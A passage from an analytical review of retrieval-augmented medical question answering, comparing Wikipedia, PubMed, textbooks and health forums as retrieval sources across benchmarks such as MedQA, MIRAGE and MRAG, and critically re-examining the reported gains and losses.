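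Individual diseases differed widely from the average. A few Wikipedia articles were very thorough, while PubMed's term counts clustered around the middle. For sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease that can affect many organs, MetaMap found 83 terms in Wikipedia and 13 in the PubMed abstracts, but redness of the eye was among the terms found only in PubMed. For cardiomyopathy, a disease of the heart muscle, it found 13 terms in Wikipedia and 23 in PubMed.

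Wikipedia's lead over PubMed also varied by type of disease. It was large for infections (14.9 terms against 9.1) and for cancers and other growths (14.4 against 7.9). PubMed was slightly ahead for genetic diseases (9.3 against 8.6) and metabolic diseases (10.2 against 9.4). Many diseases in these two groups are rare, and Wikipedia's volunteers may have written less about them.

To compare two lists of terms, A and B, García del Valle and colleagues used several measures of overlap, including the Jaccard similarity:

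J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Jaccard index (J) of two lists of terms is the number of terms they share divided by the number of different terms across both. For example, presbyopia (age-related difficulty focusing on near objects) has six terms, all of which are among the 12 for hyperopia (long-sightedness), so J is 6/12, or 0.5.

In both sources, diseases of the same class had more similar lists than unrelated diseases did. The p-values ranged from 0.0076 to 0.0098, just under the chosen threshold of 0.01, and neither source was clearly better. The two sources' lists for the same disease were also far more alike than lists for different diseases. García del Valle and colleagues concluded that Wikipedia could be as relevant as PubMed abstracts for this kind of analysis.

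The study by García del Valle and colleagues is good evidence that Wikipedia covers the symptoms of many diseases compactly. It is not evidence that the statements are correct, because MetaMap counts a term wherever it occurs. For example, the list for hyperopia includes diabetes and myopia, which is the opposite condition. García del Valle and colleagues cite earlier research that found Wikipedia about as accurate as more tightly controlled sources, but they did not check its accuracy themselves. Their comparison also leaves out most of what doctors ask about treatment. In a sample of MedMCQA's development questions, Pal and colleagues found that 22% of the answers were drug names and 11% were doses.

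### A question that both sources answer

One MedMCQA question asks which nerve is involved in meralgia paraesthetica, a condition that causes pain, numbness or tingling in the outer thigh. The options are the lateral cutaneous nerve of the thigh (the correct answer), the sural nerve, the medial cutaneous nerve of the thigh and the femoral nerve. PubMedBERT, the best reader in the 2022 comparison, got it right.

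Wikipedia's article on the condition gives the answer near the top, in almost the same words as the question. It calls the nerve involved the lateral femoral cutaneous nerve, while the correct option uses another name for it. The reader has to know that both names refer to the same nerve, since one of the wrong options, the femoral nerve, also shares a word with the passage. A picture caption in the article uses the same name as the correct option, and Wikipedia's separate article on the nerve gives both names.

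PubMed abstracts are just as direct. *Meralgia Paresthetica* (Kesserwani, 2021), a case report, begins its abstract by attributing the condition to compression of the lateral femoral cutaneous nerve. *Correlation of Histopathology and Clinical Symptoms in Meralgia Paresthetica* (Payne, Harbaugh and colleagues, 2017) opens its abstract with the same fact, then describes a single patient who had the nerve removed.

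Abstracts sometimes contain textbook facts. Case reports often begin with a definition of the condition for readers who seldom see it, whereas reports of large trials in high blood pressure don't need one. Pal and colleagues cut PubMed passages at 250 tokens, but that would not have removed the fact here, because it comes first.

The search should also be easy, because "meralgia" is so rare that it would bring up the right documents by itself. This would work even though the exam uses the British spelling "paraesthetica" and the abstracts use the American "paresthetica", which a word-matching retriever such as BM25 treats as unrelated words. If a model gets this question wrong with passages from either source, missing facts are probably not the reason.

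### A question that neither source answers directly

Another MedMCQA question is which drug needs the longest interval between doses in a patient whose creatinine clearance is below 10. Creatinine clearance measures how fast the kidneys filter the blood, in millilitres per minute. It is around 100 in a healthy adult, and a value below 10 means that the kidneys have almost stopped working. The options are the antibiotics amikacin, rifampicin and vancomycin and the antifungal drug amphotericin. The correct answer is vancomycin, but PubMedBERT's answer was rifampicin, which leaves the body mainly through the liver.

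Wikipedia's current article on vancomycin lists the key fact, the drug's half-life, in the box of data beside the text. The half-life, the time in which the drug's level in the body falls by half, is 4 to 11 hours in adults with normal kidneys and 6 to 10 days in adults with impaired ones. A reader could infer that doses should be far apart when the kidneys are impaired.

The main text suggests the opposite. It describes the half-life as short and gives this as the reason for injecting the drug twice a day, but the half-life is short only in patients whose kidneys work. The article lists recommended doses every 6 or 12 hours "with modification" and advises doctors to measure blood levels when the kidneys are impaired. It doesn't give an interval for a clearance below 10.

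The text available to a RAG system may not include the data box. Karpukhin and colleagues removed such boxes, along with tables and lists, when they built the Wikipedia index that Pal and colleagues later used. A retriever could therefore find the right article and return the sentence about a short half-life without the figures needed to correct it.

The closest PubMed abstract is *Pharmacokinetics of vancomycin in patients with various degrees of renal function* (1984), a study of 56 patients who each received an intravenous dose. The average half-life was 9.1 hours in patients with a creatinine clearance above 60, 32.3 hours in those with a clearance between 10 and 60, and 146.7 hours, or about six days, in the 36 patients with a clearance below 10. The last figure agrees with the range in Wikipedia's data box.

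No dosing interval appears in this abstract either, but it includes a formula from which a reader could estimate one. If C is the patient's creatinine clearance, then the rate at which the body clears vancomycin from the blood is

vancomycin clearance = 3.66 + 0.689 × C

The drug's clearance comes to 72.6 millilitres per minute in a patient with a creatinine clearance of 100, and 7.1 in a patient with a creatinine clearance of 5, about a tenth as much. To keep the same average level with the same dose, the interval has to be about ten times as long, so a drug given every 12 hours to the first patient would be given about every five days to the second. This calculation is rough, and doctors also have to consider how high and low the level goes between doses.

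Even this isn't enough to answer the question, which asks for a comparison of four drugs. For amikacin, the figures are in the full text of research articles. A table in *The Synergistic Activity and Optimizing Doses of Tigecycline in Combination with Aminoglycosides* lists simulated treatments for patients with a clearance of 0 to 9, all with amikacin every 48 hours. *Aminoglycoside use in renal failure*, a review of the antibiotic group that includes amikacin, also has tables of amikacin doses by creatinine clearance. A corpus of abstracts, such as the PubMed part of MedRAG, contains none of these tables.

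The reader would have to gather information on all four drugs, convert half-lives or clearances into intervals, and compare the results. A handbook with a table of doses for kidney failure would give the answer in one passage. The best explanation for this question is therefore poor fit, with missing facts contributing because the corpora had lost their tables and data boxes. Pal and colleagues did not print the passage that PubMedBERT received, so we can't tell whether it failed for the same reasons.

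The two questions, from a list of ten that Pal and colleagues published as examples, show that the better source depends on what is asked. Wikipedia and PubMed are equally good for the nerve question. For the dosing interval, PubMed is somewhat better for a system that drops data boxes, because the half-life in kidney failure is in the text of the abstract. The examples can't show how common each kind of question is.

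### What a retriever takes from a combined collection

When a system can search all the sources at once, the retriever determines how much text comes from each. Xiong and colleagues combined the four corpora of MedRAG into one, called MedCorp, with 54.2 million passages. Wikipedia supplies 55% of the passages, PubMed 44%, StatPearls 0.6%, and the textbooks 0.2%.

They then looked at the 64 highest-ranked passages for each question. A random draw of 64 from MedCorp would contain about 35 passages from Wikipedia and 28 from PubMed, and only about 40% of such draws would include anything from StatPearls or the textbooks. The retriever's choices were different:

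- Wikipedia's share was generally below 55%, as one would expect when most of its articles have nothing to do with medicine.
- Exam questions drew more heavily on the textbooks and StatPearls than literature questions did.
- The textbooks had their largest share for MedQA.
- PubMedQA and BioASQ questions drew more on PubMed.

This pattern suggests that retrievers can select the kind of text that suits a question, at least in a general way, and that a huge encyclopedia would not crowd out a few small medical sources. But retrievers rank passages by their resemblance to the question, and a textbook passage about the wrong disease can closely resemble an exam question, so the mix of sources doesn't show how many passages contained the answer.

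Researchers can check whether the search found the right text only for the literature questions, because they know which abstracts belong to those questions. For PubMedQA, the retriever ranked the right abstract first for 79.6% of the questions. Failed search is therefore a small problem when a question comes almost word for word from a paper's title. Xiong and colleagues leave the usefulness of the passages retrieved for exam questions to further research.

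### Rare and common facts

If passages add little because the model already knows the material, they should add more where it knows less. *When Not to Trust Language Models* found this pattern in general-knowledge questions, using Wikipedia page views to measure how well known a subject was. Models without passages did much worse on obscure subjects, where retrieval helped most. On popular subjects, passages sometimes misled larger models that would otherwise have answered correctly.

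The formula for fixed and broken answers shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a model correctly answers 90% of questions about common facts and 40% of questions about rare ones without retrieval. Suppose also that, in both groups, retrieved passages correct 25% of its wrong answers and make 10% of its right answers wrong. Its score would rise by 11 points on rare facts (0.60 × 0.25 − 0.40 × 0.10) and fall by 6.5 points on common ones (0.10 × 0.25 − 0.90 × 0.10). A test with equal numbers of both would show a gain of about 2 points, and a researcher who saw only that figure might conclude that retrieval hardly matters.

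There is less evidence for medicine. Liévin and colleagues showed that a trained retriever could often find the right article for a rare disease, but that test did not measure whether the article corrected a reader's answer. In term counts by García del Valle and colleagues, Wikipedia's advantage over PubMed disappeared for genetic and metabolic diseases, so Wikipedia may have the least to offer on some of the subjects where a model most needs help.

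## Comparing corpora with large language models on multiple-choice questions

A large language model can answer exam questions from an instruction, without training on examples, so researchers can use the same model throughout and change only the passages in its prompt. The 2022 comparison of Wikipedia and PubMed instead trained a separate copy of its reader model for each source. Large language models also contain more knowledge than those small readers did, so the passages can add less.

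### Early tests, 2022 to 2024

Liévin, Hother and colleagues (2022), in *Can Large Language Models Reason about Medical Questions?*, gave Wikipedia passages to InstructGPT, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters. They searched for the passages with BM25, and Xiong and colleagues later pointed out that the search included the answer options. Accuracy rose from 46.0% to 47.3% on MedQA and from 44.0% to 46.7% on MedMCQA.

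Those scores came from a prompt that asked for the answer straight away. Liévin and colleagues also tried five prompts that told the model to reason first. Wikipedia added an average of 0.3 points on MedQA and 2.1 on MedMCQA across those five. When they combined the answers from all six prompts by vote, Wikipedia lowered the MedQA score from 50.0% to 49.3% but raised the MedMCQA score from 42.4% to 48.8%.

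Frisoni and colleagues report that the MedMCQA scores come from a sample of 1,000 questions. If the runs with and without passages are treated as separate samples, a difference on either set has to exceed about 4 points to fall outside the 95% range. Only the 6.4-point gain from voting on MedMCQA is that large. Keyword search may suit the short factual questions in MedMCQA better than the long patient descriptions in MedQA.

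In *Augmenting Black-box LLMs with Medical Textbooks for Biomedical Question Answering*, Wang, Ma and Chen (2023) compared Wikipedia with the 51 English and Chinese textbooks that come with MedQA. The textbooks contain about 27 million tokens and Wikipedia about 2.2 billion. They reported that GPT-3.5 scored 13.7 points higher on MedQA and 7.8 points higher on MedMCQA with the textbooks than with Wikipedia.

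However, the two systems differed in more than their source. The textbook system rewrote and expanded each question before searching and filtered the passages afterwards, while the Wikipedia system appears to have done neither. Results for simpler versions of the textbook system allow a fairer comparison.

| What GPT-3.5 received | MedQA | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Wikipedia, found with DPR | 52.8% | 56.8% |
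| Wikipedia, found with a specially trained retriever | 54.2% | 57.7% |
| Textbooks, found with the same type of retriever | 61.2% | 58.7% |
| Textbooks, with rewriting and filtering added | 67.9% | 65.5% |

With retrieval alone, the textbooks lead by 7.0 points on MedQA, which is more than chance would explain, and by 1.0 point on MedMCQA, a difference that could be due to chance. The extra steps therefore account for about half of the reported lead on MedQA and most of it on MedMCQA.

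To train the retriever, Wang and colleagues collected questions that GPT-3.5 got wrong on its own. They gave the model 32 BM25 passages for each question, one at a time, and labelled a passage as helpful if the model now chose the right option. These labels contain errors, because a model that changes its answer at random will sometimes choose the right option. Training the retriever on them still raised the MedQA score with textbooks as the corpus from 58.6% to 61.2%.

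Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-4 Turbo, a much stronger model. Wikipedia passages hardly changed its scores, from 81.7% to 81.5% on MedQA and from 70.5% to 71.2% on MedMCQA. The full textbook system raised them to 88.1% and 74.6%. A strong model can evidently benefit from supplied text, but there is no result for GPT-4 Turbo with textbooks and ordinary retrieval, so the effect of using textbooks instead of Wikipedia is unknown.

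Frisoni and colleagues found almost no difference between textbooks and MedWiki, the Wikipedia subset built around exam answer options. They tested two 7-billion-parameter chat models on MedQA. Zephyr scored 49.6% alone, 50.4% with MedWiki and 51.4% with textbooks. Llama 2 scored 37.2%, 37.2% and 37.9% in the same order. The test had 1,273 questions, so all these differences are well within the margin of error.

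The same readers improved much more with text written for the question. Frisoni and colleagues had PMC-LLaMA, a medical model with 13 billion parameters, write five passages per question, three of them with the answer options provided. They removed any phrase that stated a guess at the answer. Zephyr's score rose to 59.7% and Llama 2's to 52.6%. Both readers could therefore use a passage that addressed the question directly, which suggests that they gained less from MedWiki and the textbooks because those passages fit the questions poorly. But PMC-LLaMA had been trained on MedQA practice questions, so its passages may have steered the readers towards its own answers.

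### MIRAGE: six models

Xiong and colleagues used MIRAGE to run the most complete comparison, testing 41 combinations of reader, corpus and retriever. They first gave six readers 32 passages each from MedCorp, the pooled corpus, selected by merging the rankings of all four retrievers. They told the readers to reason step by step both in these runs and in the baselines without passages.

The table below separates the exam sets (MMLU, MedQA and MedMCQA) from the literature sets (PubMedQA and BioASQ). Each score is an equally weighted average over question sets. Each cell shows the score without passages, then the score with them.

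| Reader | Three exam sets | Two literature sets | All five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 81.1 → 78.9 | 62.0 → 81.6 | 73.4 → 80.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.4 → 66.7 | 55.1 → 78.8 | 60.7 → 71.6 |
| Mixtral | 64.8 → 64.1 | 56.4 → 77.6 | 61.4 → 69.5 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 49.3 → 47.5 | 51.7 → 62.2 | 50.2 → 53.4 |
| MEDITRON (70B) | 54.5 → 55.9 | 60.9 → 66.6 | 57.0 → 60.2 |
| PMC-LLaMA (13B) | 47.7 → 47.8 | 59.5 → 60.6 | 52.4 → 52.9 |

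Xiong and colleagues summarised these results as an improvement of up to 18%, which is a relative figure. GPT-3.5, which gained the most, rose by 10.9 percentage points, and about seven-eighths of that rise came from the literature sets. On the exam sets, three models improved and three got worse, and none changed by more than 2.3 points.

GPT-4's overall score rose by 6.5 points, but its score fell on every exam set, from 89.4% to 87.2% on MMLU, from 84.0% to 82.8% on MedQA and from 69.9% to 66.7% on MedMCQA. The fall on MedMCQA is larger than chance would explain, even if the two runs are treated as separate samples.

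The average rose because the literature sets make up two-fifths of it but contain only 15% of the questions. Across all 7,663 questions, GPT-4 lost about 174 correct answers on the exam sets and gained about 206 on the literature sets, a net gain of 32, or 0.4 percentage points.

The loss on MedMCQA also gives an idea of how often the passages turned right answers into wrong ones. GPT-4 scored 69.9% without the passages, so about 30% of its answers were wrong. If the passages corrected a quarter of those, they must have made about 15% of its right answers wrong to produce a net loss of 3.2 points. The published results don't give the actual shares.

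Part of the gain on the literature sets comes from very low baselines. Without passages, GPT-4 scored 39.6% on PubMedQA and GPT-3.5 scored 36.0%, whereas a program that always answers "yes" would score about 55%. One likely reason is that a model without the study often answers "maybe", which is correct for only about one question in nine. With passages, GPT-4 scored 70.6%, a gain of 31 points, but only about 15 points above always answering "yes".

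### MIRAGE: Wikipedia, PubMed and textbooks

Xiong and colleagues compared the sources using only GPT-3.5, because it had gained the most from retrieval. The results may therefore be more favourable to retrieval than they would have been with another model. The scores below are percentages from the runs that merged all four retrievers.

| Corpus | MMLU | MedQA | MedMCQA | Exam mean | PubMedQA | BioASQ | Literature mean |
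|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.9 | 65.0 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 36.0 | 74.3 | 55.1 |
| PubMed | 73.4 | 64.7 | 54.8 | 64.3 | 67.2 | 88.5 | 77.9 |
| Wikipedia | 73.2 | 65.0 | 54.5 | 64.2 | 31.0 | 72.0 | 51.5 |
| StatPearls | 73.8 | 65.1 | 53.8 | 64.3 | 30.6 | 59.7 | 45.2 |
| Textbooks | 75.8 | 66.1 | 55.6 | 65.8 | 30.4 | 60.7 | 45.5 |
| All four pooled | 75.5 | 66.6 | 58.0 | 66.7 | 67.4 | 90.3 | 78.8 |

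Across all five sets, PubMed averages 69.7% and Wikipedia 59.1%. Nearly all of this 10.6-point lead comes from PubMedQA and BioASQ, whose questions are based on PubMed papers. On the exam sets, the two sources score almost the same, and neither improves on the model's own knowledge. PubMed's lead is therefore not evidence that research abstracts are the better source for general medical questions.

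Textbooks and StatPearls, both written for professionals, did worse than Wikipedia on the literature questions. On BioASQ, textbook passages lowered GPT-3.5's score from 74.3% to 60.7%, which means that at least 18% of its right answers became wrong. These passages were unlikely to contain the relevant research finding, and the model may have treated the missing evidence as a reason to answer no. The same textbooks did no comparable harm on the exam questions, so the harm also depends on the questions being asked.

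If the runs count as separate samples, a change in the mean on the exam sets must exceed about 1.9 points to fall outside the 95% range. The pooled corpus's gain of 2.3 points exceeds this threshold, but the textbooks' gain of 1.4 does not. Most of the extra correct answers from the pooled corpus were on MedMCQA, where no single source had raised the score by more than 0.3 points. Pooling may help because MedMCQA's short questions cover 21 subjects, and the best passage for each may come from a different source.

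Xiong and colleagues also ran each retriever separately on each corpus. Unlike the 2022 experiment by Pal and colleagues, their comparison shows the effect of the source with the retriever held constant. The table gives the exam means.

| Retriever | Wikipedia | PubMed | Textbooks | All four pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 63.6 | 63.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Contriever | 64.7 | 63.3 | 65.3 | 65.2 |
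| SPECTER | 62.8 | 63.8 | 64.5 | 64.7 |
| MedCPT | 64.1 | 64.9 | 65.2 | 66.0 |
| BM25 and MedCPT merged | 64.5 | 65.1 | 65.8 | 65.7 |
| All four merged | 64.2 | 64.3 | 65.8 | 66.7 |

PubMed scores higher than Wikipedia in five rows, but never by more than 1.0 point. Wikipedia scores 1.4 points higher with Contriever, which was trained partly on Wikipedia. MedCPT, which was trained on PubMed searches, does better with PubMed. Each retriever seems to work best on the kind of text it was trained on, and this effect is about as large as any difference between the two sources.

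Textbooks gave higher scores than Wikipedia with every retriever, by 0.6 to 1.7 points. Each difference is small enough to be due to chance, and the comparisons are not independent because they use the same questions. Still, the consistent lead suggests that textbooks have a small real advantage. The pooled corpus's best result was 66.7%, 2.3 points above the baseline, but its six results averaged 65.6%, a gain of about 1.2 points.

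Xiong and colleagues recommended PubMed for all kinds of medical questions because it was the only single corpus that improved the score on every set. But it did so only with the best retriever for each set, and its best result on MedMCQA was 55.5%, compared with 55.3% without passages. Their other recommendation, to pool the sources, has better support. Pooling gave the best results on both kinds of question, and adding Wikipedia and PubMed to the textbooks did no visible harm.

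### MRAG: the same sources in 2026

In *MRAG*, Li and Zhu (January 2026) repeated the comparison with some newer models and a different search method. They used the same four sources as MedRAG but grouped them into a medical corpus (PubMed, StatPearls and textbooks) and a general one (Wikipedia). They also tried live web search through Bing. Each model received eight passages, found with BGE, a general-purpose dense retriever, and could revise its first answer. Each score is an average of five runs.

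With the medical and general corpora combined, the pattern resembled that in MIRAGE. Among the four readers with the highest baselines, passages raised PubMedQA scores by 21 to 38 points, lowered MMLU scores by 0.4 to 0.7 points, and changed MedMCQA scores by −0.4 to +1.6 points.

MedQA was the exception, with gains of 2.8 to 5.8 points. GPT-4o rose from 86.5% to 89.3%, whereas the older GPT-4 in MIRAGE had lost 1.2 points on the same questions. GPT-4o may be better at ignoring useless passages, but it also received a quarter as many passages and a different prompt, so the reason for the improvement is uncertain.

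To compare the sources, Li and Zhu again used GPT-3.5.

| Source | MedQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|
| No passages | 61.5% | 36.7% |
| Wikipedia | 63.6% | 57.4% |
| Web search | 66.3% | 60.2% |
| Medical corpus | 67.0% | 68.5% |
| Medical corpus and Wikipedia | 67.3% | 68.7% |

The medical corpus beat Wikipedia by 3.4 points on MedQA. This difference is just within the margin of error for separate samples, but it might be significant in a paired comparison. Adding Wikipedia to the medical corpus made no difference. Web search came close to the medical corpus on MedQA, but the web may contain copies of exam questions with their answers.

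The search method mattered more than the source. When Li and Zhu replaced BGE with BM25 on the combined corpus, the MedQA score dropped from 67.3% to 62.1%, almost back to the baseline. In MIRAGE, by contrast, BM25 was about as good as the other retrievers on MedQA. One possible reason is that a weak ranking is more likely to leave out the useful passage when the model gets eight passages than when it gets 32.

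Retrieving text from Wikipedia lowered GPT-3.5's PubMedQA score from 36.0% to 31.0% in MIRAGE but raised it from 36.7% to 57.4% in MRAG. Wikipedia is unlikely to describe most of the studies behind these questions. The 57.4% score is close to what a program would get by always answering "yes", so the passages or the prompt may have raised it by leading the model to answer "maybe" less often. Neither study reports how often the model gave each answer.

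Some of MRAG's other results need caution. Of its 20 scores for MEDITRON and PMC-LLaMA, 15 are within 0.1 points of those in MIRAGE, although the two studies used different prompts, retrievers and numbers of passages, so those 15 may not be new measurements. MRAG also reports that Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters scores 54.1% on MedQA without passages, which is lower than the 60.6% Frisoni and colleagues measured for the version with 8 billion. Li and Zhu report that larger models gain slightly more from retrieval, based on Qwen models of six sizes. The main results don't show this pattern across model families, since GPT-4o gained less than GPT-3.5 on four of the five sets and lost slightly less on the other.

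### Textbooks against Wikipedia on MedQA

MedQA is the only exam on which several studies have compared Wikipedia with medical text using the same reader and the same type of retriever for both.

| Reader | No passages | Wikipedia | Medical text | Lead of medical text | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 51.3% | 54.2% | 61.2% | 7.0 points | Wang and colleagues |
| Zephyr (7B) | 49.6% | 50.4% | 51.4% | 1.0 | Frisoni and colleagues |
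| Llama 2 (7B) | 37.2% | 37.2% | 37.9% | 0.7 | Frisoni and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.0% | 65.0% | 66.1% | 1.1 | Xiong and colleagues |
| GPT-3.5 | 61.5% | 63.6% | 67.0% | 3.4 | Li and Zhu |

The medical text is textbooks in the first four rows and a mixture that includes textbooks in the last. It outscores Wikipedia in all five rows, but only the 7-point lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. The advantage may not extend beyond the exam these textbooks prepare students for. On MedMCQA, textbooks led Wikipedia by 1.0 point in both studies that tested the two with matching retrievers.

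GPT-3.5's score without passages ranges from 51.3% to 65.0% in this table, a larger difference than adding passages from any source made. The three studies used different prompts and versions of the model. Wang and colleagues also list random guessing at 20% on MedQA, which implies that their questions had five options instead of four. Scores from different studies therefore can't show which source is better. For example, GPT-3.5 scored 61.2% with textbooks in one study but 65.0% without passages in another. Even a large gain may partly reflect a weak baseline.

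### Textbooks against health forums

*When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, June 2026) compared professional sources with websites for the public, but did not include Wikipedia. The professional sources were PubMed abstracts and the 18 English textbooks. The websites were Yahoo Answers, where anyone could reply to a question on any topic, and HealthCareMagic, where doctors reply to patients.

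They tested five open models on MedQA and on samples of 1,000 MedMCQA and 600 MMLU questions, supplying five documents at a time. The table shows each model's average accuracy over the three sets, in percent.

| Reader | No passages | PubMed | Textbooks | Yahoo Answers | HealthCareMagic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 82.8 | 80.9 | 80.5 | 79.9 | 77.3 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 86.4 | 86.9 | 83.6 | 86.5 | 82.3 |
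| Mistral (7B) | 75.7 | 68.6 | 72.3 | 71.2 | 69.5 |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 83.3 | 79.7 | 81.1 | 81.4 | 79.7 |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 85.6 | 84.3 | 84.9 | 84.0 | 84.6 |

Passages lowered the score in 18 of the 20 cases and raised it by at most half a point in the other two. The typical loss is probably larger than the table shows. Every score with passages matches or exceeds the best result for a single retriever in the paper's other tables, so these figures seem to use whichever retriever worked best on each question set. Averaged over all retrievers and sources, the losses range from 2.3 points for the larger Qwen model to 6.5 for Mistral.

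The quality of the source made little difference. Averaged over the five models, the loss was 2.2 points with Yahoo Answers, 2.3 with textbooks, 2.7 with PubMed and 4.1 with HealthCareMagic. Textbooks are surely more accurate than replies from anonymous users, so they should have done clearly better if the passages had often supplied the missing fact. It is more likely that most passages from any source were irrelevant, and that the scores mainly reflect how much each kind of text distracted the models.

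Nourbakhsh and colleagues concluded that retrieval brings only small and inconsistent improvements, usually within 1 to 2 points. On these exam questions, however, most of the changes in their results are losses. They also wrote that the two larger models stayed within 1 to 2 points of the baseline, but Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters lost 2.8 points with textbooks and 4.1 with HealthCareMagic. The description of the question sets in the text also does not match the table's caption.

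The scores without passages raise a more serious doubt. Llama 3.1 8B scores 83.8% on MedQA, but another study reports 67.2% for the same model. On MedMCQA it scores 80.8%, 11 points more than the far larger GPT-4 scored in MIRAGE. The smaller Qwen model also scores higher than the larger one on MedQA, 83.7% to 81.9%.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues do not explain these high baseline scores. The models may have memorised some of the questions, or the scoring may have been more lenient. If the cause raised scores less in the runs with passages, retrieval would look more harmful than it is. This could happen if, for example, a longer prompt made it harder for a model to recall a memorised answer. The comparison between sources is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the baseline.

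### How much room is left

Of the strong general models in these studies, GPT-4o has the most plausible high baselines. The last column of the table below shows how many times larger than the broken share the fixed share must be for retrieval to help.

| Exam set | GPT-4o alone | With passages | Wrong answers left to fix | Fixed share needed, relative to broken share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 76.2% | 75.8% | 23.8% | 3.2 times |
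| MedQA | 86.5% | 89.3% | 13.5% | 6.4 times |
| MMLU | 93.1% | 92.5% | 6.9% | 13.5 times |

GPT-4o still gained 2.8 points on MedQA, slightly more than chance would explain. To produce that gain, the passages must have corrected at least 21% of its errors, or 27% if they also made 1% of its right answers wrong. The passages made no measurable difference on the other two sets.

Frisoni and colleagues list expert scores of 87% on MedQA and 90% on MedMCQA. GPT-4o is about level with experts on MedQA and 14 points behind on MedMCQA. Newer models have surpassed GPT-4o in general ability, so they probably leave even less room for improvement on these exams. Some of the remaining errors may be impossible to fix because some questions are faulty.

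Retrieval has more room to improve accuracy when the answer depends on a particular document. GPT-4o scored 57.2% on PubMedQA without passages and 78.3% with them. A stronger model may contain more medical knowledge, but it can't reliably report what one small study found without the paper.

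## Experiments that alter the supplied passages

A retrieval system can give a wrong answer because the search missed the evidence or because the reader failed to use evidence it had received. Both failures lower the score, and a comparison of corpora can't separate them. Suppose the passages contain the answer to a share s of the questions, and the reader is right with probability u when they do and v when they don't. Then

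accuracy = s × u + (1 − s) × v

A system with s = 0.5, u = 0.9 and v = 0.3 scores 60%, and so does one with s = 0.9, u = 0.63 and v = 0.3. Perfect search would raise the first system to 90% but the second only to 63%.

Researchers can separate the two failures by controlling the passages. If every passage set contains the answer, s is 1 and the score equals u. They can then add useless text to see how much it lowers the score, or false text to see whether the reader bases its answers on it.

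### Passages that a model judged sufficient

Nourbakhsh and colleagues ran such a test with questions from PubMedQA. They searched 16.2 million PubMed abstracts with four retrieval methods and used a language model to check whether the results contained enough information to answer each question. They kept 100 questions for which the results of all four methods passed this check. They then repeated the test with 20 unrelated documents mixed in. The table gives the scores with BM25 as the retriever.

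| Reader | No passages | Passages judged sufficient | Same, plus 20 unrelated documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 41% | 58% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 41% | 66% | 26% |
| Mistral (7B) | 46% | 51% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 (7B) | 41% | 38% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5 (72B) | 38% | 35% | 25% |

With only 100 questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of 5 points. If the runs are treated as independent samples, two scores must differ by about 14 points to fall outside the 95% range expected from chance. The larger Llama model's 25-point gain is well beyond that, but the larger Qwen model's 3-point loss could easily be chance. Still, neither Qwen model improved with any of the four retrievers, so both seem to have made little use of the passages.

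Nourbakhsh and colleagues infer that the use of evidence is a major bottleneck. This inference depends on the judge having assessed the passages correctly, and there are signs that it was too lenient. Four of the five readers scored lower with passages from MedCPT than with those from BM25, by 12 to 14 points in three cases, although the judge had approved both sets. BM25 matches words, so it easily finds the abstract whose title became the question. MedCPT may more often have returned other studies on the same topic, whose conclusions can differ from the answer counted as correct. Nourbakhsh and colleagues also caution that their experiments don't directly measure how models use evidence.

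The unrelated documents lowered the scores of all 20 combinations of reader and retriever below the score without passages. Most of these scores are also below the 33% expected from guessing randomly among yes, no and maybe. Distraction alone should not make a model worse than guessing. The models may have answered "maybe" very often, which is seldom right, or given some unusable answers.

Useless text doesn't always do this much damage. In MIRAGE, Mixtral gained 32 points on PubMedQA when given 32 passages, most of which must have come from studies other than the one the question was based on. But those passages were in order of relevance, usually with the right abstract first, and the rest were at least on related subjects.

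### How many passages, and in what order

Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 from 1 to 64 passages from the pooled corpus, doubling the number each time. On the three exam sets, accuracy rose by roughly the same amount with each doubling up to 32 passages. With eight or fewer, GPT-3.5 did worse than with none. A few passages are apparently enough to distract the model but unlikely to include the fact it lacks. Beyond 32, accuracy could fall as useless passages accumulated.

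On PubMedQA, one passage was enough for high accuracy, and adding more lowered it. BioASQ scores also rose sharply with the first passage but kept rising with more, perhaps because the evidence for a BioASQ question often comes from several papers. The best number of passages therefore depends on how well the search works and how many documents the answer requires.

*Comprehensive and Practical Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems for Medical Question Answering* (Ngo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar pattern with stronger models. Its benchmark, MedRGB, uses four of the five question sets in MIRAGE. GPT-4o proposed several search topics for each question, and MedCPT searched the pooled corpus for each topic. Each cell below gives the scores with zero, five and 20 documents.

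| Reader | MedQA | MMLU | PubMedQA | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 68.3 / 63.0 / 67.3 | 76.3 / 70.3 / 73.0 | 49.8 / 59.6 / 71.0 | 77.7 / 81.2 / 87.2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 79.2 / 77.1 / 79.5 | 88.3 / 84.6 / 87.3 | 47.0 / 60.8 / 71.8 | 82.9 / 85.3 / 90.5 |
| GPT-4o | 89.5 / 83.7 / 86.9 | 93.4 / 88.3 / 90.1 | 52.6 / 59.2 / 71.2 | 87.9 / 86.1 / 90.8 |

On both exam sets, supplying five documents lowered every model's score, and supplying 20 recovered part or all of the loss. On PubMedQA, models scored higher with 20 documents than with five, the opposite of the trend in MIRAGE. This is probably because Ngo and colleagues drew the documents at random from everything their searches had found, so a draw of five could easily miss the one relevant abstract.

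GPT-4o scored 5.8 points lower on MedQA when given five documents, a larger drop than chance would explain. But Li and Zhu found that the same model gained 2.8 points on the same exam with eight passages. In their system, the model answered first and could then revise its answer, which may have helped it keep answers that were already right.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues tested models with 1 to 50 documents, and the best number differed by model. The smaller Llama model scored highest with five, while the larger one and the smaller Qwen model did best with 25 or more. Mistral's score fell steadily after three. The larger Llama model could therefore handle dozens of documents retrieved for the question, even though 20 unrelated ones had drastically lowered its score in the other test.

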